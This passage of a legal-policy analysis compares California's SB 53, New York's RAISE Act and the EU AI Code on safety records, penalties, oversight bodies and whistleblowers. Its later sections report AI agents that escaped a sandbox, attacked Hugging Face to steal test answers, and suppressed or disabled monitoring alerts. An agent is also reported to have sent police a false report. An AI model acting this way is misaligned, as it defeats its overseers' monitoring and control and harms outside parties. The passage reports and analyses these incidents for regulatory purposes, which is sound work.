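The version of the bill that the New York State Senate passed also contained the strongest duty to keep test records in any of the American texts. It required a developer to record its tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For the test in the example, the record would have included the 400 tasks, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. A reviewer could have repeated the test with better prompts to find out whether 54 percent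 reflected the model's ability or a weak effort by the testers.

The duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible". It did not require the developer to record its reasons or to keep the model itself, without which nobody can repeat the test exactly. Still, it would have preserved evidence that the company might otherwise delete, and the 2026 rewrite dropped it without a substitute. New York's office could still require information after a critical safety incident, but a report written then cannot replace logs that the company no longer has.

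### The files that signatories keep for the AI Office

Under Measure 10.1 of the EU Code, a signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. The signatory must update these documents, give them to the AI Office on request and retain them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

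A separate paragraph requires the signatory to "keep track of" the processes, measures and "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation. The signatory must also keep track of its justifications for choosing a particular method, if it relies on that method to comply with the Code. A company that tested its model with automated tasks instead of a laboratory trial would therefore need to record its reason for doing so.

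This paragraph imposes a weaker duty than it appears to. Samwald and colleagues did not define a key decision, and they placed the ten-year rule before this paragraph, directly after the list of technical documents. A company could argue that the rule does not cover its decision records. The Code also lets the signatory leave the information scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks. Compiling old minutes is harmless, but a company with poor minutes would be tempted to write a new account and call it a compilation. The duty to keep track suggests that some record must exist from the time of the decision, though a calendar entry and a one-line email might be enough.

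A recital in the Code on serious incidents notes that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and concludes that companies must document it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to release decisions, because the people involved change jobs and forget which doubts they had.

The AI Office depends less on these files than a state official would, because it already holds the Model Report. A signatory may redact that report only where national security laws require it. Measure 10.2 allows far more removals from the public summary, to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information. The summary need only describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and a "similarly safe or safer" model needs no summary. Because officials have the original from the start, the Code doesn't need a special rule for preserving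 redacted text.

### A release in March 2027 and an attack in September 2028

Suppose the developer in the example allows only for chance and leaves a safety margin of 4.9 points instead of 12. It concludes that a score of 54 is safely below 60 and releases the model in March 2027 with ordinary safeguards. Its staff know that outside testers usually score its models three points higher than it does. A biologist on the team writes in a chat channel that better prompting would probably raise the model's score above 60.

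In September 2028, an attacker uses the model's expert-level help to release a biological agent that seriously injures 60 people. A reviewer asks why the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The table shows which records the three texts would have required.

| Record | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and conclusion | Public summary | Public summary | Full results, with the AI Office |
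| Framework in force at release | Published in 2027, but the company may have replaced it since | As in California | Unredacted copy, with the AI Office |
| Reason for accepting a six-point gap | None required | None required | Justification in the Model Report |
| Text redacted from public documents | With the company until about March 2032 | As in California | AI Office has the full documents |
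| Detailed test records | None required | None required since the 2026 rewrite | Detailed description until at least March 2037, and random samples |
| Internal-use risk | Summaries, with the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries, with the supervising office and perhaps the attorney general | Description of the model's use, in the Model Report |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | None required | None required | Account of how the company decided, but no express duty to record dissent |
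| Cause of the attack | Short statement within 15 days | Short statement within 72 hours | Root cause analysis in the final incident report |

California's reviewer would have the threshold, the score and the conclusion, but not the reasons for the conclusion. The internal-use summaries would probably not help, because they concern what the company's own staff and models might do. New York's attorney general might receive those summaries sooner, but would also lack the reasons.

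The biologist's message would survive only by luck. If the company deletes chat messages after a year, this one would disappear in March 2028, six months before the attack, and neither state law would prevent the deletion. American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, but this company would have no particular reason to expect one then.

The AI Office could open the Model Report and find that the company had allowed a margin of 4.9 points for chance and none for weak testing. Because signatories to the Code are supposed to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments, officials could then ask why the company ignored three earlier retests. They might still be unable to establish whether it chose the margin before or after seeing the score, because the framework is dated but Measure 10.1 does not expressly require dates for individual test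 runs. They would see the biologist's warning only if the company had counted it as part of a key decision.

The injured people have the least access under these laws. They could not obtain the Model Report or the state summaries through a public-records request, and the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue when a company violates it. But both state laws preserve existing remedies, so they could bring an ordinary lawsuit and ask the court to order the company to produce its emails, its test logs and its own copy of the Model Report. They might therefore learn more from a lawsuit than from the disclosure laws, if the files still exist.

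### When written reasons become evidence

Suppose a biologist at an AI company drafts the official record of a safety decision: "Outside testers usually find about three more points, so the true score may be close to our threshold. I would prefer two more weeks of testing." A lawyer changes it to: "The committee reviewed the available results and determined that the model did not reach the threshold." Both versions are true. The first would help a later reviewer understand the decision, but the lawyer knows it would also help a plaintiff persuade a jury that the company had known of the danger.

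Social media cases show how expensive such documents can be. In March 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $375 million after a jury found that it had misled users about safety, and a California jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a woman who accused them of intentionally addicting users (Northeastern Global News). The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports that plaintiffs used Meta's own research against it. Thousands of individual users, more than a thousand school districts and attorneys general in roughly 30 states are suing social media companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* reports that OpenAI, Google and Character.AI already face suits that test the same core argument against AI products.

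California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A lawyer who compares that cap with the New Mexico award will worry more about a jury verdict than about an unhelpful filing.

There is some evidence that exposure makes companies less willing to study themselves. A press article that Currier reproduces on a copyright blog reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, became a prominent whistleblower. But the clampdown began years before the verdicts, so Meta may have feared press coverage and leaks more than losing in court. The evidence about AI developers is weaker still. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose internal governance could discourage companies from examining it too closely, but they do not document a case. Defensive drafting seems to add text as well as remove it, judging by the precautionary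 passages that Mowshowitz skipped in OpenAI's system card.

The most relevant comparison is in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Measuring Risk*. It compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data. The gap could arise because companies write their filings defensively, as one would expect, or from ordinary self-promotion. The comparison also weakens the worry about candour in one respect, because these companies did keep frank internal records, which outsiders learned of through lawsuits.

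Keeping doubts private also carries legal risks. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the internal findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. A developer that publishes its doubts gives a plaintiff less of a contradiction to exploit. Good records can also help a company prove that it weighed the risk honestly. Both state laws excuse a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The biologist's draft would support that defence if the company had granted the two weeks, so it would be damaging mainly because the company had refused.

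Developers in California do not have to give reasons for a release, so it may be legally safest for them to write none. Signatories of the Code must write something, so legal caution will tend to make their reasons bland.

### Confidential filing, privilege and required doubts

Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers agree to keep their findings confidential, which can make a company more open by lowering the risk to its reputation. The state summaries and the Model Report are already filed confidentially. This protects a company from journalists and competitors, but not reliably from plaintiffs. An exemption from public-records law restricts what an agency releases, but a court can generally still order the company to produce its own copy. The Code's recital that an incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" may reassure signatories, but it doesn't bind an American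 jury.

A privilege would give stronger protection by keeping certain documents out of lawsuits. Companies can already claim privilege for communications that seek legal advice from their lawyers, which gives them a reason to route safety discussions through the legal department. But this privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and most federal appeals courts hold that a company gives it up by voluntarily showing a privileged document to a government agency. A developer could therefore have to either withhold a candid analysis from regulators to keep it privileged or write a less candid one to share with them.

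A legislature could create a narrow privilege for safety analysis. In medicine, the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the error analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations, but not patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI might keep a biologist's written objection from being used in a damages suit, while plaintiffs could still obtain the test scores, logs and final decision, and regulators could read everything.

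Even this version has a serious drawback. The biologist's objection is the best evidence that the company knew of the danger, and without it the injured people might lose a case they deserved to win. A broad privilege would also have prevented the kind of comparison the Knight-Georgetown Institute made. And companies would label as much as they could as "safety analysis".

Delaney and colleagues propose that every report include the strongest counterarguments, which might provide some of the same protection without hiding anything. A written doubt now stands out because most official records contain none, and a plaintiff can present it as a confession. If every developer had to state the best case against its own decision, a jury would expect to find one in any careful company's file. The company would still have to explain why it went ahead, and a lawyer could still choose a weak counterargument.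 A reviewer with the test logs would have a good chance of noticing a weak choice, which is another reason to regret that New York dropped the duty to keep those logs.

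## Penalties for false statements and broken frameworks

Records help an enforcer only if they reveal something the law punishes. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list the same four violations by a large frontier developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Neither law lists a bad safety decision as a violation in itself.

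### What counts as a violation

Suppose the developer with the 54 percent score releases its model without a transparency report. The attorney general can prove from the company's website that it failed to publish a required document. Because the statutes require a "compliant" document, a framework that omitted one of the ten required matters would also count as a failure to publish, as would a material change published without a justification. A thin justification is harder to challenge. The California State Assembly's committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

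The developer makes a false statement if it reports 44 percent instead of 54, and breaks its framework if it allows three days for an outside test after committing there to ten. These two violations will often occur together, because a company that departs from its framework has usually told the public that it follows the framework.

Suppose instead that the developer runs the test, publishes the 54 percent figure, holds the promised committee meeting and decides that a six-point gap is enough, although three earlier retests suggested it was not. Neither state law penalizes this poor but honest judgment, even if an attacker later uses the model to injure 60 people. The victims could still sue for negligence, but New York's act confirms that the developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

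EU law goes further, because the European Commission can fine a provider that negligently infringes Article 55 of the AI Act. Officials could argue that a developer that ignored three retests had assessed the risk negligently, even if it was sincere.

Every frontier developer must refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections in both states cover only large frontier developers. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a company with $400 million in revenue that lied about a dangerous model would break the law but owe no penalty under it. California's attorney general would need another statute to punish the lie.

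### Honest statements and reasonable ones

The exception for false or misleading statements applies only if the statement was reasonable as well as made in good faith, so a court can examine some of the company's reasoning.

If the developer's transparency report said, "The model is safely below our threshold," the attorney general could call this misleading, because outside retests and later gains in the company's earlier models pointed to an expected score of 61. Even if the executives believed what they wrote, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer that knew about the retests would have made the claim. It would probably hear experts on how well such tests measure what a model can do.

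American courts already examine opinions this way in securities cases. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A reader of "safely below" might likewise assume that the company had considered its own testing record. A California court could borrow this reasoning, though SB 53 is not a securities law and the court would not have to.

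The inquiry would have limits. Competent specialists could choose different margins, and the court should judge the statement by what the company knew at the time, not by a later attack. More importantly, the court can test only what the company has said. The sentence "The model completed 54 percent of the tasks, and our committee reviewed the result" makes no claim about safety, so a court would find little in it to call unreasonable. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by publishing fewer reasons.

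A developer can't do this entirely when it changes its framework, because it must then publish a justification. Suppose it raises its threshold to 70 percent to release a model that scored 63, but attributes the change to an "improved understanding of the risk". The justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If internal emails show that the release date was the real reason, the company did not write the justification in good faith and loses the exception. This is probably the closest either state law comes to letting a court test the reasons behind a safety decision.

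The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and fails to follow it still commits a violation. A court might reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

### What a violation costs

The table applies each law's maximum to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
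| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general only | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum for this company | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.005 percent | 0.005 percent, then 0.015 percent | 3 percent |
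| Time the company takes to earn it | 26 minutes | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | 11 days |

For a person who earns $60,000 a year, California's maximum would be like a $3 fine and the European maximum like an $1,800 fine. Both states had considered larger fines. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, and New York's 2025 version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

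A company could profit from a violation at these rates. If a release brings in $50 million a week, a developer that cuts its outside test from ten days to three gains about $50 million and risks a $1 million penalty. Some of that revenue would have arrived later anyway, but even a tenth of it is five times the penalty. Under the European maximum, the expected fine would exceed the same gain once the chance of a full fine rose above about 8 percent.

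The size of a penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations, which neither state law explains. A developer that skips a promised test and then claims to have followed its framework has arguably committed two violations, which would bring a $2 million penalty in California. New York's total would be $4 million if the false claim counts as a "subsequent" violation, but a court might apply that word only to conduct after an earlier penalty. To match the European maximum, a prosecutor would need 600 violations in California or 201 in New York.

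The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, refusing access to a model that officials want to evaluate, or ignoring an order. Breaking the Code of Practice is not an offence in itself, because the fine is for infringing the Act, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

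Companies may worry more about the Commission's power to make a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. For the release that earns $50 million a week, twelve weeks off the market would cost as much as the maximum fine. The penalty sections of the two state laws contain no such power. New York's supervising office can take action against a large developer that operates without a current registration or files a false one, but registration covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety.

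### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, meaning protections in case the model itself deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety work. It said OpenAI had released the model without them.

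OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. It said that indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked such autonomy. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

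A court could decide what the framework's sentence means without knowing much about AI. If it accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework, and its sincere belief in another reading would not excuse it. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would have to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had measured that only indirectly, and the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation unless the framework said how to measure it.

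Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A company likewise chooses every word of its framework, but courts can be reluctant to penalize anyone under an unclear rule. If that reluctance prevails, vague drafting will protect companies even more than it already does. OpenAI's position was stronger on the false-statement rule because it had disclosed its reading of the framework in the model's system card. It could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days.

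The complaint did show that outsiders can use the duty to comply with a framework to allege a violation. The Midas Project needed only the framework and the system card, not leaked documents. But it could not sue for the SB 53 penalty, and the public never learned whether the attorney general agreed with the complaint.

### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting threshold

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test of the law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days, which OpenAI says it learned of only after Hugging Face told it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal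 the answers to a cybersecurity test.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also concluded that the law did not require a report. The table applies the statute's four definitions of a critical safety incident to the attack.

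| What SB 53 counts | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of incident, but no reported harm approached 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody |
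| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last definition is the only one that doesn't require injury or property damage. Its exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive their developer. The state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than escaped through a flaw the company had missed, and that their methods revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's statement suggests that his office did not think the facts met that standard.

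A later discovery fits this definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did so by deception during ordinary work, the dispute would be over how much this had increased the risk.

The threshold is high because the legislature amended SB 53 to narrow some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one. A warning system that excludes near misses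 has limited value, since engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries learn much of what they know from near misses.

OpenAI asked for a stricter law too. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects that request with the attack. In the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors also conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

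Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is killed or injured.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but OpenAI could still owe a penalty under the law if its published framework promised controls on internal testing that the company did not apply.

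### Enforcement under older laws

State officials began questioning OpenAI within weeks. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states wanted answers from the company (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also notes reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

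On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted letters. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for disclosing such behavior (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

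SB 53 penalizes developers for making misleading statements and breaking their own policies, but the complaint's caption cites two older California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. These laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, quotes Bonta's argument that the incident "was entirely foreseeable". This is close to a negligence argument and would matter little under SB 53 alone.

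A violation of the older Unfair Competition Law is also easier to prove in one respect. A statement can count as fraudulent under that law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm, and the law has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could argue that the legislature intended the exception to protect AI developers generally, but SB 53 expressly preserves the remedies that other laws provide.

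Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could also be larger than those under SB 53. The law allows only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, but courts may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A false safety claim that appeared in thousands of messages to customers could therefore lead to far larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53.

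Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though they cannot collect its civil penalties. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups cite incidents including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to Philadelphia's police. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development, which goes far beyond any remedy in SB 53.

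Such plaintiffs might eventually be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. California courts let people treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, and in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the state's supreme court allowed this even where the other statute gave private parties no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its own penalty for the attorney general but does not expressly bar other claims. A private plaintiff in California must have lost money or property because of the practice, which would exclude most people whom a framework merely misled. New York's act states that it creates no private right of action.

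By early December 2026, no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53, and New York's penalties could not yet be imposed. In the EU, officials were still requesting information, and the Commission had announced no fine. A fine so soon would have been surprising, because the Commission must first give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

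Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. A similar effort followed in the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general opposed it. Congress passed the bill without the provision.

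President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not repeal those laws. The safety framework he set out in autumn 2026, under which companies regulate themselves, did not replace the state requirements either. The Senate negotiators' draft would replace them, but it had not become law by early December. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its past gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

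California and New York have also prepared for a federal rule that replaces only part of their laws. Either state may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but failing to meet it violates the state law. New York would also require copies of the reports.

The effect of a broader federal law would depend on its wording. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 exempted laws that apply to businesses generally. If a new statute did the same, Bonta's suit against OpenAI might continue even though SB 53 no longer applied. California could still punish misleading safety claims, but developers would no longer have to publish the frameworks and test summaries that help outsiders recognize such claims.

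## Outside checks on the stated reasons

A written reason restrains a company only if a reader can recognize a bad one and act on it. An example is the developer that released its model with a margin of only 4.9 points, although three outside retests had scored its earlier models higher. To catch the mistake, a reader has to see the margin, learn of the retests and know enough about testing to connect the two. The reader also needs some power over the company to change the outcome.

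### California's emergency office and attorney general

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives California's incident reports and internal-use summaries, but most of its work concerns fires, floods and earthquakes. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) puts the office's proposed 2026-27 budget at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions. About $2.4 billion of the budget is for grants and disaster funding. The office also runs the state's troubled replacement of its 911 system, so its managers have to divide their attention between frontier AI and other work.

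The best-documented AI expertise at Cal OES is that of one person, Michael Chen. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced that the California Council on Science and Technology had placed him there as an AI Science Advisor in June, and had placed another advisor at the Department of Technology. Chen came from METR, where he advised developers on their safety frameworks and helped review one company's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI agents, so he would probably understand why three retests matter.

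The law gives him little opportunity to use that knowledge. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Cal OES must review the critical safety incident reports that developers submit. The statute does not require the office to review the internal-use summaries, and it gives the office no role in judging frameworks or transparency reports. Nor does the enacted text let Cal OES specify the details of the assessments that companies must carry out, although Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* states that it can. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, concludes that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior.

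California's attorney general can sue, and has far more lawyers. The proposed budget gives the state Department of Justice 6,093 positions. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the department estimated that its work on this law would require only eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. It put the cost at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and said it would need new money to cover it. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final law gives to Cal OES.

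Eight people could still read everything the companies publish. If six developers each released five models a year, with a 200-page system card for each, one official reading 25 pages per working day could finish all 6,000 pages in a year. Checking what the pages report is harder. An official who doubts the 54 percent figure needs the model, the tasks and somebody who knows how to draw out a model's abilities. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and a company that honestly reports a poor margin has not broken one.

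### New York's office

New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experience with companies that assess their own risks. Its cybersecurity rules, for instance, require financial firms to base a security program on their own risk assessment and certify every year that they comply. An examiner who has questioned an insurer's low estimate of hurricanes could also question a developer's low estimate of the error in its tests. To evaluate the answer, the department would need to hire people who understand biological planning tests, and AI companies compete for the same people.

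The office could use its rulemaking power to make up for part of what the statute omits. It could, for instance, require each transparency report to state the safety margin and compare the developer's last three scores with any outside retests. The developer in the example would then have to disclose the three-point gap or make a false statement. It would still choose the margin, but anyone could see that it had ignored its own record.

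### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office has much better access than either state. It already has the Model Report, which includes the company's argument for its margin. It can request further information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model through the company's interface or source code. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

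The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Its staff also promote AI research, support European companies and work on the rest of the AI Act, and only one of the office's units specializes in safety. That year, the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the Code's main risks, which suggests it did not expect to do all the technical work itself.

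A scientific panel of independent experts, for which the Commission sought 60 members, advises the AI Office and contributes expertise that the office may lack. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which can lead the Commission to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Because the Commission decides whether to do so, panel members don't automatically see the companies' reasons.

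The AI Office is the only official reader that could catch the developer's mistake using documents it already has a right to receive. It would probably do so only after the release.

### Outside evaluators

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe their use of third parties, but not to use any. A company could comply by writing, "We did not involve third-party evaluators in assessing this model," provided its own framework had not promised otherwise. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes July 2025 amendments to SB 53 that would have added a requirement to implement recommendations on third-party assessments from the governor's working group, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

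Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The Code makes an exception if the model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A signatory that relies on either exception must justify it in the Model Report. If it found no one, it must also take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer in the example would therefore find it hard to justify keeping a margin of 4.9 points if it lost its only independent test.

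An outside test can also be too small to check a company's claim reliably. Suppose the evaluator has time for only 100 new tasks of the same kind, and the model's true success rate is 54 percent. Chance could move the result by nearly 10 points in either direction, so the evaluator could not reliably tell a model at 54 percent from one at 60. Narrowing the uncertainty to 3 points would take about 1,060 tasks. If a report mentions "independent testing" without giving the test's size, its duration and the evaluator's access to the model, readers have little basis for judging whether the test could have contradicted the company.

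Evaluators may also hesitate to contradict the company that pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a 2013 experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Pollution is easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, so rechecks might do less to keep AI evaluators honest. But the incentive to please a client is the same, and neither the state laws nor Appendix 3.5 prevents a developer from choosing its own evaluator.

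The pool of qualified people is also small. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors call on California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Some of the report's contributors have since changed jobs. Chen, a co-author, now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, who helped lead the governor's 2025 working group, has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find a reviewer who has never worked for a developer and doesn't hope to.

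An outside evaluator that finds a serious flaw may be unable to tell anyone but the developer. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting a danger or assisting an official investigation. If an evaluator's contract forbids it to publish and the developer ignores its findings, the evaluator risks losing its access and income by going to the attorney general.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

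Employees have the best access because they can read the messages and drafts that never reach an official document. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

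Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the status of the investigation and inform officers and directors of all reports every quarter, leaving out any officer or director a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

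The final text of SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than California's expert working group had advised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The article reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted a narrower definition of who is protected in the last weeks of negotiations with industry. "Illusion" is too strong a word, because California's general whistleblower law still protects every employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53. The narrower definition matters when an employee wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

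The table applies the California rules to three people who know something about the release in the example.

| Person | What the person knows | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist who tests models for the developer | The safety margin ignores three earlier retests | Probably a covered employee, but needs reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger |
| Product manager at the developer | The company raised its threshold to meet a release date, then published a different reason | Protected for reporting a suspected false statement, but probably not for reporting a danger |
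| Tester at the outside laboratory | The developer ended the test early | None against the developer, which can end the laboratory's contract |

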